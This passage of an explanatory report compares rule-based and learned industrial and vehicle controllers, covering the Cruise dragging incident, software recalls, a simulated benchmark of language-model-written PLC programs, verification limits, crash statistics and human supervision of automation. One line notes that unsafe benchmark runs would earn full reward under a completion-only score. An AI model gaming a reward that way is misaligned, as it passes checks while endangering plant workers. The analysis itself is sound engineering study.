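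Koopman, citing Exponent's calculations, says that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had begun braking as soon as she entered its lane. Exponent's own summary says that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first collision. When she landed in the lane, the car was about 6.6 metres away and travelling at 8.2 metres a second. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed 4.8 metres to stop. That leaves about a fifth of a second to detect her and apply the brakes, which a computer might manage but a human driver could not.

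The car's next error is harder to excuse. To determine which side of the car had been hit, its collision detector used the woman's last tracked position. Just before the impact, the laser sensors detected only her raised leg, and the tracked position was wrong. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact.

Because of that conclusion, the car was set to pull over in the outermost lane, a milder response than an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not classify the spot as a stopping place. The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove forward with the woman underneath.

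The car dragged her about 6 metres and reached 12 kilometres an hour. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not identify or track them. The car stopped because her body was holding back a wheel, and the software treated the mismatch in wheel speeds as a malfunction. Otherwise, according to Koopman, it might have gone on for up to 30 metres.

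Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or other hardware, and no software fault that could have contributed. The car behaved as designed, but the design was inadequate for what happened. Exponent says an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

The car's second movement was only partly a failure of learning. Exponent concluded that the software's difficulty recognising the woman as a pedestrian did not contribute to it, because after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a person. A wrong position estimate triggered a response that engineers had apparently specified in advance. Taum Sauk's pumps had likewise followed their rules on a false water level reading.

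### One flaw in every car

The same collision software ran in Cruise's other cars. The company recalled it in November 2023, and NHTSA (2023), the American road-safety regulator, listed 950 vehicles as potentially affected. Cruise sent a software update over the air to its whole supervised test fleet.

An earlier recall involved two versions of Cruise's software that could mispredict how articulated buses and lorries would move, according to *Ads software error may cause crash* (2023), a copy of the regulator's record. The fault potentially affected 300 vehicles, and a newer version of the software corrected it.

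A large fleet also encounters rare situations sooner. Suppose a fault appears once in a million kilometres. A car that drives 100 kilometres a day would encounter it about once in 27 years, while a fleet of 950 such cars would do so about every ten days. The company can learn from the first case and correct every car, but until it does, they all have the same weakness.

A correction can also leave a fault in place across a whole fleet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported that cars were still passing its buses after Waymo first updated the software. A car may pass a stopped bus because it fails to recognise the flashing lights, or because it recognises them but responds wrongly. These faults need different repairs, but an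 observer can't tell them apart by watching the car.

Flaws that spread between sites are less of a problem in factories and process plants for now. Yokogawa trains each controller for one particular unit, so a flaw in the controller at Yokkaichi would not automatically appear at Fadhili. Suppliers of driverless mine trucks are closer to Waymo's position, since they can run the same software at dozens of sites. Flaws in fixed rules can spread the same way if many machines receive the same program.

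### Behaviour that nobody can read in advance

A trained neural network consists of numbers, not readable instructions. For example, a small network for Yokogawa's rig might take the six measurements, pass them through two layers of 64 units, and score the five valve movements. It would have 4,933 adjustable numbers, whereas a PID loop has three gains. An engineer could read all of them and still not know what the valve would do with the level at 12 per cent and both flows falling.

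CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that this makes errors harder to diagnose and can lengthen recovery from a fault. In the Cruise investigation, for example, Exponent went through recordings frame by frame over several days and questioned Cruise's engineers. It still said it had not had time to evaluate every relevant aspect of the software.

Some learned models are much easier to inspect. Scaramuzza and Tamburri asked four experts what causes the force peaks on the cable guide and collected seven suggestions, such as steering making the guide scrape the side of the trench. They turned these into model inputs, each with its own weight, and checked whether each weight kept the same sign from cable to cable. Engineers can read such a model almost like a formula. Adding the experts' knowledge also halved the false alarms. This approach may not work for camera images, because nobody can list the relevant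 features in advance.

### Programs written by AI, tested in a simulated plant

A PLC program written by AI can be wrong even though engineers can read it. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by giving six language models 100 tasks that involved positioning machinery or moving workpieces. A simulated plant then ran each program under several conditions, such as with a slower gripper, for a total of 473 combinations of task and condition.

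In one typical mistake, a program commands a gripper to close on a workpiece, waits for a fixed time, and raises the lift. If the gripper takes slightly longer than that to close, the lift goes up empty. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks whether the gripper is holding anything.

Kim and colleagues scored task success and safety separately. A run succeeded if the plant reached the required state in time and by the required steps. A run counted as a safety violation if the program broke a stated constraint, for instance by sending conflicting commands or moving a machine without the required interlock. Each model wrote three programs per task, for a total of 1,419 runs, and could not test or correct them.

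Before a program could run, it had to pass an entry check, which tested only for the permitted structure and the right inputs and outputs. In the table, task success is a share of all 1,419 runs, and the last two columns are shares of the runs that passed the entry check. The safety column is calculated from Kim and colleagues' counts.

| Model | Passed the entry check | Task success | Safety violation | Failed, unsafe or both |
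|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 62.7% | 16.6% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 61.2% | 14.9% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 53.4% | 21.1% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 49.2% | 26.3% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 65% | 38.3% | 27.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 2.2% | 26.5% | 87.7% |

GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 84 per cent of runs on both easy and medium tasks, but in only 24.5 per cent on hard tasks, in which separate jobs share equipment. Slow programs explain little of the drop, since no model's success rate rose by more than 1.4 percentage points when Kim and colleagues doubled the time allowed.

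Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the job in 758 runs but broke a safety constraint in 71 of them. Those 71 runs would have earned the full reward if it had depended only on finishing the job.

The entry check is far weaker than formal verification, in which software searches a mathematical model of a program for any way to break a stated property. Kim and colleagues also tested four methods that add their own checks, with GPT-5.5 writing the programs. Two of them, Agents4PLC and LLM4PLC, use formal verification. Agents4PLC verified its programs for 11 of the 100 tasks, and those programs succeeded in 37 of 40 runs with no safety violations. For another 69 tasks, verification ran out of time, and those programs succeeded in 148 of 354 runs and violated safety constraints in 85.

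LLM4PLC completed its formal check within Kim and colleagues' two-minute limits for only one task, and it checked the plan rather than the finished program. All three runs of that program succeeded. These results do not show how much formal verification helps, because the tasks that passed may have been easier.

The three failures among the verified runs all came from one program, which had to release a workpiece onto a receiver. A sensor would confirm when the receiver had the piece, but the program waited for that confirmation before opening the gripper, so it waited forever. Agents4PLC had generated both the program and the properties for the formal check, and both contained the same misreading of the sensor, so the faulty program passed. This was a common-cause failure, like that of two gauges in the same bowed pipe.

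These are simulations, and Kim and colleagues have not compared the simulated plant's responses with measurements from real equipment. No engineer reviewed the programs, though one presumably would before a real machine ran them. But the tasks were solvable, since the researchers' own reference programs succeeded in all 473 combinations without a safety violation. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial plants.

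### A frozen gauge

A hypothetical fault in the water tank can illustrate the difference between the two kinds of controller. Suppose the setpoint is 60 and the tank's level gauge freezes at 55, much as Buncefield's gauge stuck.

As in the first section, the PID loop keeps opening the valve. The proportional and derivative terms stay constant, but with Ki at 0.1 per minute, the integral term adds 0.5 percentage points to the valve opening each minute. A valve that starts at 60 per cent is fully open after 80 minutes, and the tank will overflow unless the separate overfill trip works. An engineer can calculate this failure before the tank is first filled.

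A learned controller that was never trained on a frozen gauge has no specified response to one. It might hold the valve still, because a steady reading during training usually meant that inflow and outflow were balanced, or it might immediately open the valve fully. If it also receives flow readings, it might do better than the PID loop, but nobody could rely on that.

Engineers could test the learned controller's response by freezing the gauge in a simulator. The result would apply only to the combination of readings they tried, and six measurements with 20 possible values each have 64 million combinations. If engineers anticipated frozen gauges, they could also include them in the training. But they could then also give the PLC a rule that sounds an alarm when the valve has moved 10 points and the level reading has not changed.

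Learned and rule-based controllers both act on a false reading unless something else exposes it. A trained model with fixed weights can also be as repeatable as a rule, giving the same command every time it receives the same inputs. Its commands can vary if it keeps learning in service or if its designers build in randomness, as developers of language models usually do. Camera images never repeat exactly, so a driverless truck may respond differently on two trips that look identical to a person.

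| | Rule-based system | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | A wrong or missing rule, a bad setting or a later change | Gaps in the training data or simulator, an incomplete reward, misperception |
| Repeatability | Same inputs and stored values, same command | The same, if the weights are fixed and nothing is random |
| Visibility before use | Engineers can read the logic and calculate many responses, but may miss how rules interact | Engineers depend mostly on tests, except with very simple models |
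| Spread | Often one site, unless several use the same program or setting | Every machine with the same version, sometimes through a single update |
| Repair | Correct the rule or setting and test the whole function | Change the data, simulator or reward, retrain, and test again for new faults elsewhere, or add a fixed limit |

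## How much safety can tests and operating records prove?

Engineers can examine a controller before it runs or count its failures afterwards. If the controller uses fixed logic, they can do much of the assessment beforehand because they can read the program.

### Checking fixed logic before use

The cheapest check is to have a second person compare the program with its specification. A reviewer might have caught the misspelt signal name at Taum Sauk, but reviewers can miss errors in long programs.

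If a program is small enough, engineers can test every case. Eight on-off inputs have 256 combinations, and a test rig that needs 10 milliseconds for each one finishes in under three seconds. Thirty inputs have 1,073,741,824 combinations, which would take the same rig about 124 days. Programs that remember earlier inputs have more cases to test. If an output depends on the inputs in the last three scans, eight inputs give nearly 17 million sequences. A ten-minute timer on a 10-millisecond scan runs for 60,000 scans, and the inputs may change during any of them.

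Formal verification replaces these trials with a proof. Engineers state a property, for example that the inflow valve receives a "close" command whenever the level is at 90 per cent or above. Software called a model checker looks for any sequence of inputs that violates the property, and can rule out large groups of states at once. If it finds such a sequence, it prints the inputs so the engineers can trace the fault.

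*Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a complete safety program at GSI, a German centre for heavy-ion research. The program keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams. It has too many possible configurations to test them all. GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, a team at the European physics laboratory CERN wrote the program, and a separate CERN team verified it.

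The verifiers could not read all of the program's code, because Siemens supplies some ready-made functions without disclosing theirs. One of these functions reports an error if a device does not give the expected feedback in time. The verifiers ran it in a simulator, recorded its outputs from scan to scan, and wrote about 100 lines of code that behaved the same way. Their proof for the whole program therefore assumes that this replacement also matches the Siemens function in situations they did not record.

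The teams corrected the discrepancies until the program matched its formal requirements. Across CERN's verification projects, the most common discrepancy was an incomplete requirement rather than a programming bug. For example, one requirement may be to switch an output on when signal A arrives and another to switch it off when signal B arrives, with no rule for both arriving at once. When that happens, the PLC carries out whichever instruction comes last. Fernández Adiego, Lopez-Miguel and Tournier (*Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software*, 2022) also found both bugs and specification gaps in another CERN program before it went into service. They say the method needs fewer manual steps and faster software before it can become common in industry.

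A proof shows only that a program meets its stated requirements, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the model checker could undermine the proof itself. At Taum Sauk, formal verification should have exposed the misspelt signal name, but not that the probes hung too high, because the program did not include the height of the wall.

### What engineers can show about a learned controller

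Most evidence about a learned controller comes from simulation. A simulator can run through years of operation in days and include faults that nobody would cause on purpose in a real plant. However, testing a controller in the same simulator it was trained in will not reveal the simulator's own errors. If the simulated valves never build up scale, the tests cannot show how the controller copes with a valve that does. The six-month operator review at Yokkaichi was valuable because it used the real column.

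Engineers can also prove some properties of a neural network. In a common design, each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. The small network imagined earlier for Yokogawa's rig has 128 such units, so there are up to 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, patterns of active and inactive units. Within each pattern, the network is a linear formula. Verification software can rule out many patterns at once, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of units. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved several properties of networks with 300 units each, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Newer tools handle much larger networks, but mostly for narrower questions, such as whether tiny changes to one image can change the network's answer.

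These proofs usually cover the network alone. An engineer might prove that the rig's network always closes the valve when the tank level is above 90 per cent. Proving that the tank never overflows would also require a model of the tank and the valve, and the software would have to analyse the tank, valve and network together over many steps. For a truck's camera, even stating the property to be proved is hard, because nobody can write down exactly which images contain a person.

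Learning-based control theory offers guarantees for the controller and the plant together. Suppose a controller checks a tank once a minute, and a fixed rule makes it shut the inflow if the tank is at least 85 per cent full. If the level can never rise by more than 2 percentage points a minute, it cannot pass 87 per cent, whatever the controller has learned to do below 85. But if the supply pressure increases and the tank fills at 6 points a minute, the proof no longer applies because its assumption about the fill rate is false, and the level could reach 91 per cent before the next check.

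Schoellig and colleagues list more advanced guarantees of the same kind. In the table, "stable" means that a plant settles after a disturbance instead of swinging more and more widely.

| What the computer learns | What engineers can prove | What they have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers in a fixed formula for the plant | The plant stays stable and within its limits | The formula has the right form, and its errors stay within known bounds |
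| A Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty | The plant stays within its limits with a stated probability | The model describes the plant's behaviour and the measurement noise suitably |
| A network that imitates model predictive control | The plant stays within its limits despite imperfect imitation | The imitation error stays within the safety margin |
| Settings for an existing type of controller, such as PID | Whatever that type already guarantees | The same as for that type |

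A precise-looking guarantee can rest on a bad assumption. For example, if the formula used to model the plant has the wrong form, the calculated uncertainty may be too small. None of these guarantees covers the trial-and-error controller at Yokkaichi, so its operating record matters more.

### What a clean record proves

How much does running without a failure prove? Suppose a controller fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, in conditions that do not change. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

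P = e^(−λn)

A high rate makes a long clean run unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the 95 per cent upper bound. The true rate may be much lower, but the clean record alone does not show that.

Control Global reports 840 hours of direct control in the first test at Yokkaichi and more than four years of routine use since. The table applies the formula to both periods and to the time needed to reach the upper limit of SIL 1.

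| Hours without a failure | Upper bound per hour | Failures this often remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 840 (35 days) | 3.6 in 1,000 | One every 12 days |
| 35,040 (four full years) | 8.6 in 100,000 | One every 16 months |
| 300,000 (34 years) | 1 in 100,000 | One every 11 years |

The controller is not a safety function and needs no SIL, because separate alarms and interlocks protect the column. SIL 1 is used here only for comparison, and its limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to functions that work continuously. A single failure would raise the time needed to show that the controller meets that limit from 34 years to about 54.

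The four-year figure also overstates the running time because it includes shutdowns, and Control Global gives no total of running hours. If the column stood idle for a tenth of the time, the bound would rise to 9.5 in 100,000. Strictly, the count should also restart whenever someone changes the controller, as Yokogawa did after the first test. That test took place in January and February, so it gave no evidence about summer heat. The results from the later years are also less specific than those from the first test, since ENEOS reports only that the model caused no problems.

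Safety functions that act only on demand are easier to test, because testers can count demands instead of hours of operation. If an overfill trip closes its valve in all 300 tests, the upper bound on its failure probability is about 1 in 100, the limit for SIL 2. Still, 300 tests in one afternoon would not reveal a valve that jams after standing unused for a year.

### Why testing cannot reach the highest levels

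Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing such software for long enough to prove its reliability is impractical. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

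Butler and Finelli also examined two ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

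Alternatively, several teams can each write a version of the same program, and the system can use the answer that most versions give. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Different teams had presumably made mistakes on the same difficult cases. A year of testing without a joint failure would not prove independence, because joint failures might happen only once in ten years.

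Butler and Finelli call it "infeasible" to prove by testing that failure rates are below 1 in 10 million per hour, which is where SIL 3 begins. The upper limit of SIL 1 is a hundred times higher, so proving it by testing is slow but not hopeless. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that only "relatively modest" reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

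### Getting by with fewer hours

The figure of 34 years applies to one machine running in real time, with no other evidence. A hundred identical machines would together collect 300,000 hours in 125 days. This is realistic for driverless trucks if they run the same software and encounter the full range of conditions. A hundred trucks running through one dry season would collect plenty of hours without being tested in mud.

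Butler and Finelli also show that a slow system can be tested in less time if the tests run faster than real time. A controller that makes one decision every 15 minutes would make 1.2 million decisions in 300,000 hours. If a computer could simulate and check each decision in a tenth of a second, the whole test would take about 33 hours. The reliability of the result would depend on the accuracy of the simulator, which has to produce rare situations about as often as the plant does. Someone also has to specify what counts as a wrong decision.

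Evidence about a system's structure can reduce how much testing has to prove. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers should design critical systems with few interacting parts and simple ways of failing, so that they can prove the systems' properties. A relay that shuts a valve at 95 per cent is easier to justify than a neural network because an engineer can list nearly everything that could go wrong with the relay.

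Conservative Bayesian methods combine such evidence with operating hours. Suppose a review of the design leaves assessors 90 per cent confident that a controller fails no more than once in a million hours. To be cautious, they assume that a good controller fails exactly that often, and that a bad one fails just over once in 100,000 hours, which makes the two as hard to tell apart as possible. After 83,000 clean hours, or about nine and a half years, the probabilities of such a record are 92 per cent for the good controller and 44 per cent for the bad one. Bayes' rule then raises the assessors' confidence to

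(0.9 × 0.92) / (0.9 × 0.92 + 0.1 × 0.44) = 0.95

They reach 95 per cent confidence that the controller meets SIL 1's limit in under a third of the 34 years. The shorter time comes entirely from their initial confidence. If they had started at 50 per cent, they would have needed 37 years, longer than with the simple formula. The method is therefore only as reliable as the reasons for that first figure, and an assessor who depends on the supplier may be tempted to choose a high figure.

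### Robotaxis and human drivers

Waymo's cars have the most useful public record of any large learned system, because the company publishes its mileage as well as reporting its crashes. The latest peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divides crashes into eleven types. Jang (2026) notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Waymo lists the study among its own safety research.

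*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, is an outside check from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. It compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Waymo still wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage, but the researchers decided which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes to the police. So the researchers read every report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police.

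By that test, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 3 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on only two crashes.

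The choice of baseline affects the result even more. Waymo's own comparison, which covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026, showed 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. For San Francisco it assumes a human rate of 6.71 such crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS give 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. The IIHS figure covers police-reported crashes across the whole urban area, and the years also differ. Waymo's own rate there, 0.67, is 90 per cent below its baseline but only about 47 per cent below the IIHS one. Its cars do better against either baseline, but anyone quoting the percentage should say which one it uses.

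Both baselines include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. This makes sense for estimating the effect on today's traffic, but it sets a low standard for a robotaxi that replaces a sober taxi driver in a new car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in recent models with driver-assistance features. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

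Injury figures also favour robotaxis because many of them are empty. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, Waymo's car had nobody inside. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 per cent of the difference in how often driverless and human-driven crashes injure someone. How a company describes a crash can also affect the count. Jang used a language model to determine from the companies' accounts which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model's output matched in only seven of them.

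The record up to 2024 is too short to show whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance. By the 3/n formula, the upper bound for Waymo is 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate. Waymo's longer record is more informative, and shows 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. However, the latest peer-reviewed paper the company lists covers only 56.7 million miles.

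These results describe one company, and most of its rivals publish little or no mileage data. Teoh and colleagues found 41 crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars that they considered serious enough to count, but they could not calculate a comparable rate without the mileage. They also caution that Waymo's figures may not apply to other companies or to cities it has not yet entered. Waymo changes its software as it expands, so its mileage covers many versions.

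### Driverless trucks in mines

Mining companies and their suppliers often say that driverless trucks have made mines safer or have caused no injuries. There seems to be no public, peer-reviewed study comparing injuries per hour for driverless and staffed haul trucks at similar mines. The companies count their own incidents and decide which injuries a truck "caused". For example, the water-cart driver in Western Australia was hurt in a collision with a driverless truck, but a company could attribute the injury to the unmarked junction.

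Suppliers prefer to publish tonnes moved, which is a poor measure of risk. A truck that hauls rock around an empty pit for a year adds a lot to the total but endangers almost nobody. A more useful record would list hours driven near people and other vehicles, along with near misses and injuries.

When a mine introduces driverless trucks, it removes drivers from the cabs and may also restrict access and rebuild its roads. If injuries then fall, workers benefit whatever the cause, but the drop does not show that the software avoids obstacles better than a driver would. Separating these effects would require comparing the mine with one that made the same changes to its roads but kept its drivers.

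Even a year without injuries may not show that driverless trucks are as safe as staffed ones. Suppose 100 driverless trucks each run for 6,000 hours without injuring anybody. The upper bound on their injury rate is 5 per million truck-hours. If staffed trucks at a similar mine cause 4 injuries per million truck-hours, the driverless ones could still be slightly worse.

### From one plant to the next

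Engineers can use a valve's failure record at another plant because valves of the same type wear out in similar ways under similar conditions. A learned controller's record is harder to transfer. A controller trained for another column would start with no operating hours. A driverless truck may run the same software at a new mine, but the dust, roads and other traffic will differ.

Yokogawa can, however, reuse its procedure for introducing a controller. One would judge that procedure by the number of plants rather than the hours of operation. With so few plants, the approximation 3/n is too rough, so one would use the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If three plants followed the procedure without trouble, the share of future plants with trouble could still be as high as 63 per cent. Thirty trouble-free plants would lower the bound to about 10 per cent, provided that suppliers also reported the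 projects they had abandoned.

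## Can a person who only watches catch a failure in time?

A system that has passed its tests and has a clean record can still fail in ways that nobody has seen yet. Companies often rely on a person to catch these failures, such as the operator who can turn off the controller at Yokkaichi or the monitor in charge of 100 mine trucks. That person has to notice the failure, understand it and act before it does damage.

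### The tasks left over for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and they usually include taking over when the automatic system fails.

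Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, which fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new level by hand with few adjustments, and it settles smoothly, while beginners overcorrect and make it swing around its target. An operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may control the process like a beginner. The fault that forced the takeover probably makes the process harder to control than usual.

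People who run a plant by hand also keep track of what it is doing and what it will do next. Bainbridge says that these operators may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this knowledge. Someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do that.

Bainbridge worried that the automatic plants of her day relied on skills their operators had learned from manual control, which later generations of operators would lack. The same could happen at Yokkaichi. Its operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes until 2022, but people hired since then have presumably had little reason to. Operators get the least practice when a system hardly ever needs intervention, so such systems may need the most spending on training.

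### Why watching fails

Experiments published in 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if hardly anything happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to detect rare faults, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm stops working. Some plants make operators write readings in a log to keep them attentive, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

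A good controller can also hide a fault. Suppose the water tank from the first section develops a slowly growing leak, and the PID loop opens the inflow valve by another percentage point every hour to compensate. If the valve starts 40 per cent open, the level stays almost exactly at 60 for 60 hours, until the valve is fully open and the level begins to fall. An operator who watches only the level learns of the leak two and a half days late. Bainbridge proposes that the automatic system also monitor for unusual movements, which here would mean an alarm on the valve's position.

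Fast or complicated decisions are even harder to supervise, because operators cannot check them one by one and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this monitoring "an impossible task" when a company has installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

Some operators take back control. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Running it by hand at least gave the operators some practice.

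### What experiments have found

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the main statistical evidence for Bainbridge's concerns, a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-authored. It covers 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA). The degree is higher when a system does more of the work of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The name "lumberjack effect" comes from the idea that taller trees fall further.

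The table gives the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and each result. A value of 1 would mean the result always rose with more automation, and −1 would mean it always fell.

| Result | Experiments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| People's awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
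| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore helped in normal operation but hurt after a failure. Awareness fell in five experiments, stayed the same in four and rose in two, so the finding on awareness is weaker than the average suggests.

People's performance after a failure dropped most between systems that only analysed information and systems that also chose the action. Very few experiments comparing the two measured performance after a failure, but in those that did, its correlation with the degree of automation was −0.90. People who still have to choose the action may stay better prepared to take over.

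*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment with a similar result. In one condition the computer found and identified a target, but the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation.

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead tested licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power station. The crews' awareness rose with more automation, and their performance after failures did not show the predicted drop. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study did not properly test the effect.

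The disagreement matters because a control room is more like the nuclear simulator than a student laboratory. Licensed crews have presumably practised many failures, the kind of training Bainbridge recommended. If so, both results could be right, and the nuclear crews would show what training can prevent. It would be risky to expect the same from a remote monitor with a few weeks' training.

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. also found little sign of the trade-off in a complex control task. People reported a lower workload as automation increased, even during disruptions, and their performance varied least at the highest level. A middle level of automation gave much of the benefit, possibly at lower cost.

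There seem to be no public experiments from 2025 or 2026 on people supervising AI in a control room or remote centre. Expert operators are hard to recruit for such work, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has developed methods for testing control-room tasks on novices. The closest recent research concerns drivers. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies of partly automated cars because earlier findings conflicted. Some studies had found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, while others had found about the same mental workload as in manual driving.

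### 275 alarms in 11 minutes

People cannot watch a quiet screen for long, so they depend on alarms. A serious fault can set off hundreds of them at once. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, hours after a storm had disrupted the plant. According to the official investigation, the two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

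The table compares this with the targets in the IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which apply to each operator's console. It also includes a count Esso's investigators once made over a 12-hour shift, reported in Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The figures for the two plants are converted to ten-minute averages.

| | Alarms in ten minutes |
|---|---|
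| Target for steady operation | about 1 |
| Target for the busiest ten minutes | 10 or fewer |
| "Poor" for the busiest ten minutes | more than 20 |
| Esso, one 12-hour shift | 118 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | 250 |

Even if the two operators at Milford Haven had split the alarms equally, each would have received more than 12 times the target number of alarms for the busiest period. The IChemE Safety Centre assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the process recover. At that rate, 275 alarms would take one operator about 46 hours. Many were probably symptoms of the same fault, but the operators first had to work out which.

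HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists other obstacles besides the alarms. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and people tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had more time to suspect the valve, but the screen would still have shown it as open.

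Companies can remove many alarms before an emergency. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. An alarm that doesn't meet both conditions might be better as a log entry, or as an automatic action if a person would not have time to act. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests starting with the few alarms that repeat most often. It also recommends giving only about 5 per cent of alarms the highest priority.

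Human Factors 101 says many hazardous plants would struggle to meet these targets. The targets are written for large plants with a central control room. The 2021 figures draw partly on the third edition of EEMUA 191, a widely used guide to alarm systems. The fourth edition adds material on remote sites, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024).

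### A warning 0.2 seconds before the collision

An alarm can also come too late to be useful. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

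The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. *Blind Spot* reports that Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow gradually. It alerted the driver about 0.2 seconds before the impact. At 64 kilometres an hour, a car covers less than 4 metres in that time.

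A driver watching the road, which had street lighting, would not have needed the alert. If she took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared, the car would have stopped in about 50 metres. To stop in time, she would have had to notice Herzberg about 2.8 seconds before the collision.

The safety driver was looking down towards her phone. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video on it. The NTSB found that she had been driving for about 19 minutes, so her attention had failed well within the half hour in Bainbridge's paper. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors.

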